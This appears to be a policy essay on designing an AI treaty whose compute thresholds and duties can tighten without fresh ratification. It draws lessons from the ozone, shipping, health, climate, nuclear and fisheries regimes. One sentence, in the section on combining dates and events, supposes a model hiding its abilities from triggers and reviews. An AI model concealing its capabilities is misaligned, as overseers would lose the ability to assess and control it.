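A rich country that had ratified a promise to halve its CFC use by 1998 had to stop using CFCs by 1996, except for uses that the parties agreed were essential. International law did not require the country to ratify this stricter commitment.

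Two clauses made it easier to keep tightening. Under the 1987 text, the 50% step would take effect unless the parties voted to stop it, by a two-thirds majority that also represented two-thirds of consumption. Governments that wanted a weaker treaty would therefore have needed a large coalition to block the cut. The London adjustment then committed the parties to a review in 1992 "with the objective of accelerating the reduction schedule", so they had agreed on the direction of the review before it began.

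The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex A* gives developing countries a later schedule, with a freeze in July 1999 at their average level for 1995 to 1997, a 50% cut in 2005, an 85% cut in 2007 and a complete phase-out in 2010. The last three dates are ten years after the London dates for rich countries, so the faster Copenhagen schedule never applied to developing countries. According to UNEP's *Achievements in Stratospheric Ozone*, annual production of all the controlled chemicals fell from more than 1.8 million tonnes in 1987 to about 45,000 tonnes by the end of 2010.

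### Why the parties kept agreeing

A quick procedure only helps if governments want to use it, and the ozone treaty gave them several reasons to. Its expert panels provided a shared account of the damage and of where industry could replace the chemicals. An adjustment has to draw on these assessments, so a government that opposed an adjustment had to argue with scientists and engineers the parties had jointly chosen. But the panels cannot tighten a limit. Bad news about the ozone layer leads to a proposal and a meeting, so an adjustment is closer to a fast review than to a trigger.

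Industry also had substitutes. One group, HCFCs, damages the ozone layer less than CFCs do. In 1990 the parties listed HCFCs as "transitional substances" and required countries only to report how much they made and traded, then added limits later. This is a good model for AI, because a duty to report is much easier to accept than a limit and produces the data needed to set one.

The London Amendment created a Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries' agreed extra costs of compliance. If a developing country declared that it could not comply because the money fell short, the parties could not begin non-compliance proceedings against it until they had met to decide what to do. In effect, developing countries' obligations depended on rich countries providing the funding they owed.

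Trade rules made it costly to stay out of the Protocol. Parties had to ban imports of the original controlled chemicals from non-parties from 1990, and exports to them from 1993. The London Amendment counts a country as a non-party for any chemical whose limits it hasn't accepted. A government that ratified the Protocol but refused a later amendment could therefore lose its trade in the chemicals the amendment covered, unless the other parties found that it was complying anyway.

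AI has a partial equivalent for most of these. Joint testers could replace the panels, and access to advanced chips could replace the trade rules. Substitutes are harder to find. While a refrigerator cools about as well with a different gas, a company that has to stop below a capability limit has no other product to sell that does what the stronger model would have done.

### What still needs ratification

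Adjustments apply only to chemicals the treaty already covers. To add a chemical, the parties must amend the Protocol, and an amendment binds only the countries that ratify it. The 1987 text included a line that seemed to let such additions take effect by a two-thirds vote. Governments deleted it in 1990, choosing even in this unusually flexible treaty to let each country decide whether to accept controls on a new chemical.

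The meetings in London and Copenhagen each produced an adjustment and an amendment, and both times the adjustment took effect sooner. London's adjustment took eight months, while its amendment, which added several more chemicals and the Fund, took 25. The *Montreal Protocol Handbook* dates Copenhagen's adjustment to 22 September 1993, ten months after the meeting. Copenhagen's amendment, which added controls on HCFCs and the pesticide methyl bromide, took nearly 19 months, according to the United Nations' *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1992).

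These figures understate the gap, because an amendment enters into force once a small number of countries have ratified it, and the rest can join whenever they like. The Copenhagen Amendment now has 197 parties, but it took many years to reach that number. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 covers HFCs, which replaced CFCs and don't harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. It took effect fairly quickly, but the US Senate didn't approve it until September 2022, almost six years after negotiators agreed on it. An AI treaty would be of little use if the United States were outside it for that long.

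### Silence as consent

Shipping treaties use tacit acceptance, under which a change takes effect on a set date unless enough parties object. Governments turned to it in the 1970s because several sets of amendments to the 1960 convention on safety at sea had all failed to get the acceptances they needed under the older method.

Governments adopt amendments to the technical rules of SOLAS, the current safety convention, by a two-thirds vote. Under the text published by i-law, a legal database, an amendment counts as accepted after two years, unless two-thirds of the governments voting choose a different period of at least one year. It fails if, within that period, more than a third of the parties object or the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage. Otherwise it enters into force six months later for all parties except those that objected. This procedure doesn't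 cover the convention's articles or the general provisions in its first chapter. Changes to those parts bind only the governments that accept them, according to the convention text reproduced in South Africa's *Merchant Shipping Act, 1951*.

MARPOL, the convention on pollution from ships, has similar rules. A change to an annex is blocked if a third of the parties, or parties with half the world's tonnage, object. Otherwise, it is accepted after a waiting period of at least ten months and takes effect six months later, so the minimum is 16 months from adoption. A new annex needs active acceptance by two-thirds of the parties, which must together have half the tonnage.

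A shipping nation has more ways to resist a tightened rule than a party to the Montreal Protocol does. It can vote against the rule, recruit others to block it, or exempt itself. But an exemption often gains it little, because its ships still have to call at ports in countries that apply the rule.

### The dispute over shipping emissions

In 2025 governments tried to use tacit acceptance for something much bigger than a technical update. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, had drafted a Net-Zero Framework as an amendment to an existing MARPOL annex. It would limit greenhouse gas emissions per unit of energy in a ship's fuel. Ships that exceeded the limit would have to buy "remedial units", and the money would go into a new fund.

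Governments approved the draft in April 2025, with 89% of the voting parties to the annex in favour, according to ENGINE's *IMO Net-Zero Framework vote delayed by one year after chaos session*. The figure overstated support. *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), an account by the shipowners' association BIMCO, notes that many countries with strong views abstained and that the United States did not attend. In August the US government rejected the framework, calling it a worldwide carbon tax that an "unaccountable UN organisation" would impose on Americans, as quoted in GTR's *Momentum on landmark IMO net-zero deal “fading” after talks postponed*.

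Riviera's *International community falls short of adopting landmark rules to cut shipping emissions* reports that the United States and Saudi Arabia proposed replacing tacit acceptance with explicit acceptance when governments met in October to adopt the framework. Two-thirds of the parties, with at least half the world's tonnage, would then have had to accept the framework formally. The draft's fixed dates were based on a 16-month wait, and BIMCO worried that some duties might have fallen due before the rules were in force. The proposal was within the rules, since MARPOL lets the parties choose explicit acceptance when they adopt a change to an annex, but it was also a convenient way to defeat the framework without winning the argument about its content.

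The parties never voted on this proposal. Instead, they voted 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions, for Saudi Arabia's motion to adjourn for a year, according to *Extraordinary IMO MEPC meeting fails to adopt Net-Zero Framework* (2025) by CIMAC, an engine industry association. China and India voted for the delay, while Greece, Cyprus, Japan and South Korea abstained. Excluding abstentions, only 46% of countries voted to continue, and the framework needed two-thirds to be adopted. Some of those who voted for delay may still have supported the framework, as China now does. But tacit acceptance applies only after adoption, so it couldn't help a proposal that had lost the support it needed to be adopted.

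A year later the framework is weaker and still not adopted. The committee met again from 30 November to 4 December 2026 and did not put it to a vote. *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026) reports that governments agreed on an outline for a new text that would bring the rules into force in 2029, two years later than planned. The United States and Saudi Arabia still oppose compulsory carbon pricing. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that the outline replaces two sets of emission targets with one that would later split in two, at an unspecified date. It would also let companies meet their obligations by investing in cleaner shipping, possibly at a profit. Talks resume in the spring, and the adjourned session could reopen on 15 October 2027, but the IMO's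 secretary-general stressed that the outline "is not agreed text", as The Shipping Tribune's *IMO moves towards convergence on new rules to cut ship emissions* reports.

Routine amendments still go through under this procedure. At the October 2025 meeting, governments had bundled the framework with some routine amendments to the same annex, including stricter air-pollution rules for ships in the Northeast Atlantic. They separated those rules from the framework and adopted them in the spring of 2026, according to IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee “back on track” towards consensus* (2026). The framework, by contrast, would use the procedure to introduce a global charge and a new fund, and several delegations now argue that compulsory payments don't belong in that annex at all, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026).

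A number in an annex can be as contentious as a new duty if enough money depends on it. The Maritime Executive's *Ahead of MEPC 85, Little Change in Position* (2026) reports that governments broadly accept the formula for measuring a fuel's emissions but disagree about how steeply the limit should fall. That limit determines how soon shipowners must pay for cleaner fuel.

### Opting out of the health rules

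Once the World Health Assembly adopts an amendment to WHO's International Health Regulations, the amendment binds every party that doesn't reject it or enter a reservation by a deadline. Countries that object can't stop it from binding the others, however many object.

The Assembly adopted the latest amendments, including the new "pandemic emergency" level of alert, on 1 June 2024. The United States rejected them in July 2025, arguing that they would let WHO interfere with American health policy, and Italy rejected them in the same month. The amendments took effect for most countries that September. This was quick for a text covering nearly every country in the world, and the United States and Italy didn't have to comply.

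Letting members opt out of amendments can leave them bound by different rules. In 2022 the World Health Assembly shortened the time for rejecting future amendments to the International Health Regulations from 18 months to 10. Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia rejected that change, so they kept the longer deadline, and the 2024 amendments could not bind them until a year after everyone else. Such differences are tolerable in public health because a country that reports outbreaks promptly helps its neighbours even if others don't. But if either the United States or China could opt out of a tighter limit on frontier AI, the other would have no reason to accept it.

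### What an AI treaty could borrow

An AI treaty could put its numbers and lists in an annex that the parties can adjust, and keep the kinds of duty in the main text. The division might look like this:

| Adjustable annex | Main text, changed only by ratification |
|---|---|
| Amount of training compute that requires notification | The duty to notify |
| Pass marks for dangerous capabilities, and the list of approved tests | The limits that apply when a model passes the mark |
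| How many hours a government has to report an incident | Any right of foreign inspectors to enter a site |
| Technical standards for securing model weights | Any power of an international body to stop a training run |
| How often inspectors visit | Compulsory payments |

The annex would also need a range for each number. If the treaty allowed the notification threshold to move only between 10²³ and 10²⁶ operations, legislators would know the strictest rule they could be accepting. The Montreal Protocol has no such range, so a 50 percent cut could become a ban.

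Existing procedures would be too slow for AI if an AI treaty copied their waiting periods. They all require six months' notice before governments vote. The table adds those six months to the time from adoption to entry into force, and shows how much training compute would grow over the whole period if it quadrupled every year.

| Procedure | From proposal to effect | Growth in training compute |
|---|---|---|
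| Montreal adjustment (London, 1990) | 14 months | 5-fold |
| MARPOL tacit acceptance, at its fastest | 22 months | 13-fold |
| SOLAS tacit acceptance, at its fastest | 24 months | 16-fold |
| Amendment with ratification (Kigali) | 32 months | 40-fold |

But those periods suit industries that must redesign refrigerators or refit ships. A developer can comply with a new notification threshold in days, so an AI treaty could allow 30 days' notice and another 30 before the change takes effect. Compute would grow by about a quarter over those 60 days. The European Union's power to change its compute threshold has a three-month objection period, which suggests that legislators can accept a period much shorter than 16 months.

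Even so, no voting procedure is fast enough to respond to a model that has just crossed a threshold. The parties should use adjustments to keep the thresholds sensible between crises, and crossing a threshold should trigger the agreed duty without a vote. They could also let a compute threshold fall automatically as algorithms improve unless they vote to stop it, just as the parties to the Montreal Protocol could have voted to stop the CFC cut agreed in 1987. They would separately have to choose whether such steps follow the calendar or a measurement.

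Voting rules would be harder to copy. A double majority works among nearly 200 countries because no single country can block a decision. In a treaty that depends on the United States and China, requiring a majority on each side would give each of them a veto. Weighting votes by computing power, as shipping weights objections by tonnage, would probably let the United States block anything by itself. Realistically, both governments will have to agree to every adjustment. The procedure then couldn't tighten a limit over either one's objection, but it would let them skip ratification. That would still help considerably, since most of the delay with Kigali came after the negotiators had finished.

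### Who consented to the new limit?

The main objection is democratic. Legislators can read a treaty before they ratify it, but they may never vote on the changes officials later make to its annexes at meetings abroad, even though those changes alter the law for companies and citizens at home. The American complaint about an "unaccountable UN organisation" is a crude version of this serious objection.

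In *NRDC v. EPA*, a 2006 case about exemptions for methyl bromide, a federal appeals court held that decisions the parties to the Montreal Protocol made after ratification were not law that American judges could enforce. The court added that treating them as law would raise serious constitutional questions about handing legislative power to an international body. The case did not involve adjustments, which the Protocol expressly makes binding. Still, drafters of an AI treaty should expect a company to bring the same challenge against an adjusted threshold.

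Supporters of these procedures can answer that the legislature consented by approving the procedure along with the treaty. This is convincing if the treaty limits what officials can change, but much less so otherwise. A legislator who voted in 1988 to halve the use of CFCs could fairly have said in 1993 that a ban, even if better, was a different policy.

Legislatures can also link domestic law to treaty adjustments themselves. In the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990, the US Congress set its own schedule for phasing out ozone-depleting chemicals and instructed the Environmental Protection Agency to speed it up if the Montreal parties adopted a faster one. American companies then had to obey a domestic regulation that Congress had authorised, which avoids much of the problem in the 2006 case. Congress could do the same for AI by passing a law that automatically applies an adjusted threshold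 within a range Congress has chosen.

Under tacit acceptance, the waiting period gives a legislature time to object, but this is less of a safeguard than it sounds because few legislators follow the work of technical committees. If silence counts as consent, a parliament can consent to an adjustment it has never heard of. A rule requiring the government to send every proposed adjustment to the legislature on the day it arrives could fix this. AI would need the period shortened to 30 days, which would make such a rule more important but also harder to use.

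If each side had a veto, an AI treaty would be open to a narrower complaint than the one about shipping. The American president could bind the United States to an adjustment that the Senate had not seen, but a foreign majority could not. Presidents already make many binding agreements without the Senate, but the stakes here would be unusually high. Limiting adjustments to a fixed range would contain some of the risk. The power to adjust could also expire after, say, five years unless each country's legislature renewed it. If it expired, the treaty's existing limits should stay in force, because otherwise a government could escape them by persuading its legislature not to act.

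## Should rules tighten on fixed dates or on events?

Even a treaty that can tighten without ratification needs a rule for when to tighten. The parties could meet on fixed dates to decide, or agree that the rules will change whenever a certain event happens. Some fisheries bodies mix the two. Scientists reassess a fish stock on schedule, and a fixed formula turns their estimate into a quota.

### What the Paris cycle has produced

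The Paris Agreement of 2015 is the best-known treaty that tightens on fixed dates. Every five years each government submits a new climate pledge, known as a nationally determined contribution. Under the rule of progression, each pledge is supposed to go beyond that country's last one. This ratchet is weak because governments write their own pledges and nobody can reject one that barely improves on the last.

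In the latest round, pledges for 2035 were due on 10 February 2025, and only 13 of the 195 parties published theirs in time, according to Carbon Brief's *DeBriefed 14 February 2025* (2025). The countries that missed the deadline produced 83% of global emissions. UNFCCC's *2025 NDC Synthesis Report* (2025) shows that the UN climate secretariat had 64 new pledges by the end of September, covering about 30% of 2019 emissions. Most governments eventually submitted pledges. UNFCCC's *Draft text* (2026), a draft decision from November's climate summit, counts 167 by 18 November 2026, 21 months after the deadline.

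The delay would matter less if the new pledges had been much stronger than the old ones. The UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) projected 2.3–2.5°C of warming this century if governments fully met their pledges, down from 2.6–2.8°C a year earlier. But 0.1°C of that drop came from a change of method, and the coming American withdrawal would cancel another 0.1°C. The report concluded that the new pledges had barely changed the outlook. In October 2026 the programme's figure was 2.6°C, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) also gives 2.6°C for the 2030 and 2035 targets, unchanged from the year before.

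The agreement's defenders can point to a longer-term fall in projected warming. Some projections made before 2015 were above 4°C, and the draft decision presents the fall to about 2.6°C as progress under the agreement. Cheaper solar and wind power probably explain some of that fall, and governments might have adopted them without the agreement.

The deadline seems to help. Governments may strengthen an existing pledge at any time, but Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2025) reports that only 13 countries, with less than 1% of global emissions, had updated their 2030 targets by September 2025. A deadline that most governments missed still drew a far greater response than the open option to update. The ratchet's weakness is that it fixes the direction of change but not the size. An AI treaty that copied it would also need a minimum step, or a government could comply by tightening a limit by 1%.

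### A cycle without a ratchet

Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, also hold a review about every five years. They have no duty to tighten the rules, and they adopt a final document only by consensus. They have now failed to adopt one three times in a row.

The latest NPT review conference ended on 22 May 2026 after four weeks of talks among 130 states. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that an important obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. American diplomats insisted on keeping the sentence, and Iran refused to accept it. In 2022, Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant. In 2015, the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East.

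Goodman (2026) concludes in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that NPT review conferences shouldn't focus on regional issues, even if they can't ignore them. This is good advice for AI too, because if the United States and China reviewed their whole AI relationship at once, a dispute over Taiwan or chip exports could easily stop them from updating a test score.

The treaty's obligations don't depend on the outcome of a review, so they survived all three failed reviews. That is reassuring if the existing rules are adequate and change slowly. But the last successful review was in 2010, so an AI threshold that could change only at a successful review would have stayed the same for 16 years.

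### How much changes between meetings

If a quantity doubles every *d* months and the parties meet every *T* months, the quantity grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*d*) between meetings. A capability measure that doubles every six months doubles ten times in five years, growing 1,024-fold. The table also shows the shorter doubling time of 3.6 months that METR's recent results suggest.

| Time between reviews | Growth if it doubles every 6 months | Growth if it doubles every 3.6 months |
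|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1,024-fold | about 100,000-fold |
| 1 year | 4-fold | 10-fold |
| 6 months | 2-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 3 months | 1.4-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 1 month | 1.1-fold | 1.2-fold |

Even the ozone treaty's four-yearly assessments would allow 256-fold growth at the slower rate. To limit growth between meetings to 50%, the parties would have to meet every three and a half months at the slower rate and about every two months at the faster one. Technical staff could manage that, but ministers probably couldn't, and at the faster rate any dispute they failed to settle would come up again about two months later.

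These figures cover the whole gap between meetings. If a development occurs at a random time, the average delay before the next meeting is half the gap. With yearly reviews, that is six months, or one doubling at the slower rate. Any time the parties then spend deciding adds to the delay.

Fixed dates work much better for changes that everyone expects. To keep up with more efficient algorithms, a treaty could schedule its compute threshold to fall to a third of its value every January, without a meeting. The threshold would be wrong only to the extent that the forecast was. If efficiency grew fivefold a year rather than threefold, the threshold would be 4.6 times too high after three years, which is bad but far better than the 125-fold error from never lowering it. A fixed schedule can't respond to a surprise, such as a new training method that makes small models dangerous in the month after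 a review.

### The trigger that Europe turned down

Rules tied to events can change without waiting for the next meeting, and a frightening enough event can speed up diplomacy even without a trigger agreed beforehand. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986, governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents that September, and it was in force by the end of October. However, it only requires them to report accidents, and it took a disaster to get it. A trigger agreed beforehand is meant to get governments to act as quickly before a disaster happens.

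With an event trigger, somebody still has to decide whether the event has happened, and the people affected don't know when it will. The European Union considered such a trigger for the AI Act and rejected it. The Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in employment or border control, were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. Companies were supposed to have technical standards to follow by then. But the European standards bodies missed a deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that has since been updated.

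In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that the duties apply six months after it decided that adequate help with compliance was available, or 12 months after for certain AI built into regulated products. If no decision came, they would apply on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* explains that a formal Commission decision would have been needed to start the countdown to the duties, even if standards already existed. The Commission would therefore have decided when its own trigger was met. William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2025), a law firm's guide, told clients that nobody knew when the decision would come and advised them to keep preparing.

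The Council of member states and the European Parliament both rejected the condition and kept only fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. In comments to the Council of the EU (2026), Ireland called predictable extensions essential for legal certainty. The resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), applies the duties from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed high-risk uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. It does not tie these dates to standards, although its preamble gives the standards' lateness as a reason for the delay and urges the Commission to have support ready in time.

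The fixed dates give companies certainty only if legislators keep to them. The new regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties it postponed would have begun. By October the standards bodies had published one of the missing standards and were still working on the rest. If those are also late, legislators will have to decide again in 2027 whether to postpone the duties. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that the EU has only given itself more time.

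I think the Commission's rejected proposal was better in one respect, because an early decision could have brought the duties forward, whereas legislators settled for the longest delay the proposal allowed. For the listed uses that delay is 16 months, in which a measure that doubles every six months grows more than sixfold. But the proposal tied the duties to readiness to comply rather than to danger. Rivals writing a treaty should be wary of waiting for readiness, because a government that didn't want a limit could be slow to help write the standards. The Commission's final dates would have protected against this, and they are the part most worth copying.

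### Letting a formula set the number

Fisheries managers have a third option, called a harvest control rule. Scientists estimate the size of a fish stock, and a formula the members chose beforehand converts the estimate into a quota. A common version allows boats to catch a fixed share of a healthy stock and reduces that share in proportion once the stock falls below a set level.

Suppose the share is 20% and the set level is one million tonnes. A stock of 1.2 million tonnes gives a quota of 240,000 tonnes. At 800,000 tonnes, the share falls to 16% and the quota to 128,000 tonnes. At 500,000 tonnes, the share is 10% and the quota is 50,000 tonnes. The quota changes at each assessment without anyone having to declare an emergency. As with adjustable compute shares, a small error in the stock estimate changes the quota only a little.

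In 2011, the members of the Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna, including Japan and Australia, adopted a formula for setting catch quotas. The spawning stock was then around 5% of its unfished size. Scientists had first tested candidate formulas in simulations of many possible futures, much as Lempert tests strategies. The members now set quotas for three years at a time, and the total can't change by more than 3,000 tonnes from one period to the next. They also have a procedure for exceptional circumstances that the simulations didn't cover. The total rose from 9,449 tonnes in 2011 to 20,647 for each year from 2024 to 2026, while the stock recovered to more than 20% of its unfished size. Members have followed the formula, except that they phased in the first increase more slowly than it allowed.

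This is encouraging, but the formula has mostly allowed members to catch more, so following it hasn't been hard. They made their painful cut of about 20% in 2009, before they had a formula.

Mackerel in the northeast Atlantic is a harder test. Each year the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea, a scientific body, applies a standard rule to its estimate of the stock and advises a maximum catch. The coastal governments often accepted that total but couldn't agree on how to divide it, so each set its own quota. In 2021 the quotas added up to about 40% more than the advice. For 2026 the Council advised a maximum of about 174,000 tonnes, 70% less than it had advised the year before. Britain, Norway, Iceland and the Faroe Islands agreed on a total of about 299,000 tonnes, a large cut but still about 70% above the advice.

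Two differences probably matter. The tuna commission's members had agreed on national shares as well as on the formula, and they had agreed to be bound by the result, while the mackerel governments could treat their formula's result as advice. If an AI formula produced a single limit on computing power for the world, the United States and China would still have to negotiate their shares of it, as the mackerel governments did. A formula that set each country's obligation, or applied the same percentage to every company as the AI Futures Project's compute shares do, would avoid that second negotiation.

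A formula also depends on data that everyone accepts. In 2006, reviews suggested that catches of southern bluefin tuna had been well above the reported figures for years, so scientists had been working with inaccurate catch data. Honest analysts can also disagree. In October 2026, two UN bodies published estimates, six days apart, of how far the latest climate pledges would cut emissions by 2035. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that the UN Environment Programme estimated a cut of 11–15% from 2025 levels, against the 45% needed for the smallest possible overshoot of 1.5°C. Hürriyet Daily News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* reports that the UN climate secretariat estimated 6%, against a need of roughly 60% from 2019 levels. The baselines may explain part of the gap, but a treaty that used "the expected cut" in a formula would still have to specify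 whose estimate it meant and how they should calculate it.

AI negotiators would be in a worse position than either group, because no measure of AI capability is as well established as tonnes are for measuring fish. For now, a formula makes most sense for adjusting numbers that both sides can calculate, such as a compute threshold.

### What applies if nobody agrees

All of these designs can end in a meeting that fails to reach agreement, so the parties need to decide beforehand which rules would then apply. In the Non-Proliferation Treaty the old rules continue. In other agreements they can expire. In late 2020 the governments that manage tuna fishing in the eastern Pacific couldn't agree on new conservation measures, and the existing ones were due to expire on 31 December. An emergency meeting extended them days before the deadline. A third possibility is that the rules tighten unless the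 parties agree otherwise, as with the CFC cut in the original Montreal Protocol. Snapback, the automatic return of a suspended measure, works in a similar way.

When only two governments need to agree, the choice of default limit may matter more than how often they meet. Suppose one wants a limit of 100 units of compute and the other wants 25. Both must consent to any change from the default, and each prefers limits closer to the one it wants.

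| Default | What they can agree on |
|---|---|
| 120 | Something between 80 and 100 |
| 50 | Nothing, so 50 applies |
| 10 | Something between 25 and 40 |

With a default of 50, raising the limit makes the stricter government worse off and lowering it makes the looser one worse off, so they won't agree to change it. With a default of 10, both want a higher limit, but the stricter government won't go above 40, because 40 is as far from its preferred 25 as 10 is. Real negotiators can trade concessions on other subjects, so the outcome is less predictable than this. Still, if the default is "no change", the government that wants looser rules usually only has to wait.

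Parties to an agreement should choose a default they could accept, because even a harsh one meant to give everyone a reason to negotiate may well take effect. In 2011, the US Congress passed a law under which broad spending cuts would follow automatically unless a bipartisan committee agreed on savings. Members of both parties disliked the cuts, as intended, but the committee still failed to agree. The cuts began in March 2013, and Congress later relaxed the spending limits several times.

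A formula could supply such a default. If the parties couldn't agree on a new compute threshold, the threshold could move by the measured gain in algorithmic efficiency since the last review, within a range fixed when they signed. They could still agree on another number, but no party could keep the old one by refusing to negotiate. To prevent a government from freezing the threshold by withholding data, the formula could assume that efficiency had kept growing at the last measured rate, or slightly faster. Fisheries scientists have often done something similar by advising an extra 20% cut in catches for stocks with poor data.

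### Using dates and events together

Fixed dates and event triggers fail in different ways, which is the main argument for using both. Suppose a danger appears at a random time during the year and a trigger catches it at once in 80% of cases. With the trigger alone, the other 20% go unanswered indefinitely. With a yearly review alone, the average wait is six months. With both, the average wait is 0.2 × 6, or 1.2 months, provided that the review finds what the trigger missed. That assumption is optimistic if a model hid its abilities, since the trigger and the review might both miss the danger.

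The European episode raises the objection that companies and officials want to know when their duties will begin. A treaty could partly answer this by setting a latest date for each obligation, allowing an event to bring it forward, and guaranteeing a minimum period of notice after the event. Companies and officials would then know the latest start date and the shortest notice they could get, though not the exact start date. The Commission's six months of notice would be too long for frontier AI, but a few weeks would be enough for a duty such as reporting a training run.

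Using both event triggers and scheduled reviews also gives governments more chances to dispute their obligations. A government that lost an argument in March over whether an event had occurred could reopen it at the review in June. This is another reason to let events bring duties into force and have reviews adjust only the numbers. But governments might fight less over a disputed event if they knew the obligation would take effect within the year anyway, because winning would only delay it by months.

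No default protects against two governments that both want to relax the rules. If Washington and Beijing each decided that a limit was too burdensome, they could agree to lift it at the next review, just as Congress lifted its own spending limits. The treaty could slow them down by requiring a published risk assessment and a waiting period before any loosening takes effect, but they could agree to remove those requirements too.

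## Would rival states sign in advance?

Even a treaty with workable triggers, review dates and defaults needs signatures from the United States and China. The two governments can accept a trigger without agreeing about the danger, and a simple numerical example shows how much that helps.

### The case in numbers

Suppose joint limits on frontier AI lower each country's payoff by 2 but, if the danger is real, spare it a loss of 10. Under an agreement that imposes the limits immediately, a government will sign only if it puts the chance of danger above 20%.

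Now suppose the limits apply only when an agreed indicator fires. As in the earlier example, the indicator catches 80% of real dangers and gives a false alarm in 10% of harmless cases. By signing, the government gains an average of 0.8 × (10 − 2) = 6.4 if the danger is real and loses an average of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 if it isn't. If *p* is the chance that the danger is real, the government signs when 6.4*p* is more than 0.2 × (1 − *p*), which is true when *p* is above about 3%.

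| Government's estimate of the danger | Expected loss with no agreement | With limits now | With a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.20 | 2 | 0.27 |
| 5% | 0.50 | 2 | 0.37 |
| 40% | 4.00 | 2 | 1.56 |
| 70% | 7.00 | 2 | 2.58 |

A government that puts the risk at 5% and one that puts it at 40% can't agree on limits today, because the first would refuse. But both gain from the trigger, and the second prefers it to immediate limits. Immediate limits become the better choice only for a government that puts the risk above about 53%, where the harm from the trigger's misses outweighs the benefit of waiting.

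This result assumes that both sides comply, the limits work, and neither government knows who will be ahead when the indicator fires. If a government sees only a 50% chance that both sides will comply and the limits will work, it needs to put the danger above 8% to sign the trigger version and above 40% to sign limits now. If it sees a 20% chance or less, it signs neither, however dangerous it thinks AI is. Wagman similarly argues that restraint is rational only for a government that is confident its rival is restrained too.

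### Experiments with a hidden threshold

The numbers also don't account for the fact that nobody knows which level of capability is dangerous. In theory this matters a lot. Barrett, in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, argues that if countries know where a catastrophic threshold lies, and gain enough by avoiding it, the threat of crossing it in effect enforces their agreement, because each country knows what will happen if it doesn't do its share.

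*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested this on 400 students in Germany, who played in groups of ten for real money. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each, and every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, the players proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

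When players knew the threshold, 18 of 20 groups avoided the loss. Knowing the exact size of the loss, rather than only that it would be between €10 and €20, made no significant difference. But when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, 16 of 20 groups were certain to suffer the loss, and the other four had at least an 80% chance of it. Groups facing this uncertain threshold had proposed higher targets than groups that knew the threshold, but then bought about half as many chips.

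Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, looked for the amount of uncertainty at which cooperation breaks down:

| Where the threshold could be | Groups out of ten that were sure to avoid the loss | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 (the rest had at least a 30% chance) | 80% |
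| 140–160 | 0 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 | 18% |

The breakdown comes where the theory predicts. If the threshold lies somewhere in a range of 20 chips, one more chip reduces the chance of losing €15 by one in 20. That reduction is worth €0.75 to the buyer, or €0.80 with the €0.05 payment, but an expensive chip costs €1. The same chip is worth €8 to the group, but the buyer pays for it alone. In a range of ten chips, it is worth €1.55 to the buyer, who should therefore buy it if the others are doing their share. The buyer breaks even at a range of just under 16 chips.

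No one can locate a dangerous AI capability nearly that precisely. Even METR's measure of current models has been uncertain by a factor of two. So fear of the danger probably won't keep two rivals within a limit. A treaty can set an exact limit, but crossing it would not itself cause a catastrophe, so the parties have to attach a penalty. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest trade restrictions like those in the Montreal Protocol. Their results also suggest negotiators should argue less about how bad an AI disaster would be and more about where to set the limit.

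Students who decide once, for a few euros, are a rough stand-in for governments. The United States and China could watch each other for years and respond, which should make cooperation easier. The players also all knew the same odds, so the experiments did not test disagreement about the odds, which triggers are meant to get around.

Hurlstone, White and Newell came closer to these conditions in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, where groups of six contributed over ten rounds. Groups that knew the threshold, $120, had a 90% chance of avoiding the loss. Groups that knew only that it was between $0 and $240 had a 42% chance, which is poor but much better than in the one-shot game. Some groups received a surprise warning halfway through that narrowed the range. Narrowing it to $84–156 did not help, leaving the chance at 38%. Narrowing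 it to $108–132 raised the chance to 61%, although with so few groups the increase could be luck. A treaty trigger is also a warning that arrives partway through, so a vague one may change little.

### Racing up to the line

Even the successful groups did little more than they had to. With a known threshold of 150 chips, they bought 151 to 156 on average. In the version with the precise warning, another $2 from each player would usually have made the group completely safe, but only 20% of groups gave that much.

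States may treat a limit as a target. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped most warships other than battleships and aircraft carriers at 10,000 tons. Most existing cruisers were smaller, but the major navies soon began building new ones up to the cap.

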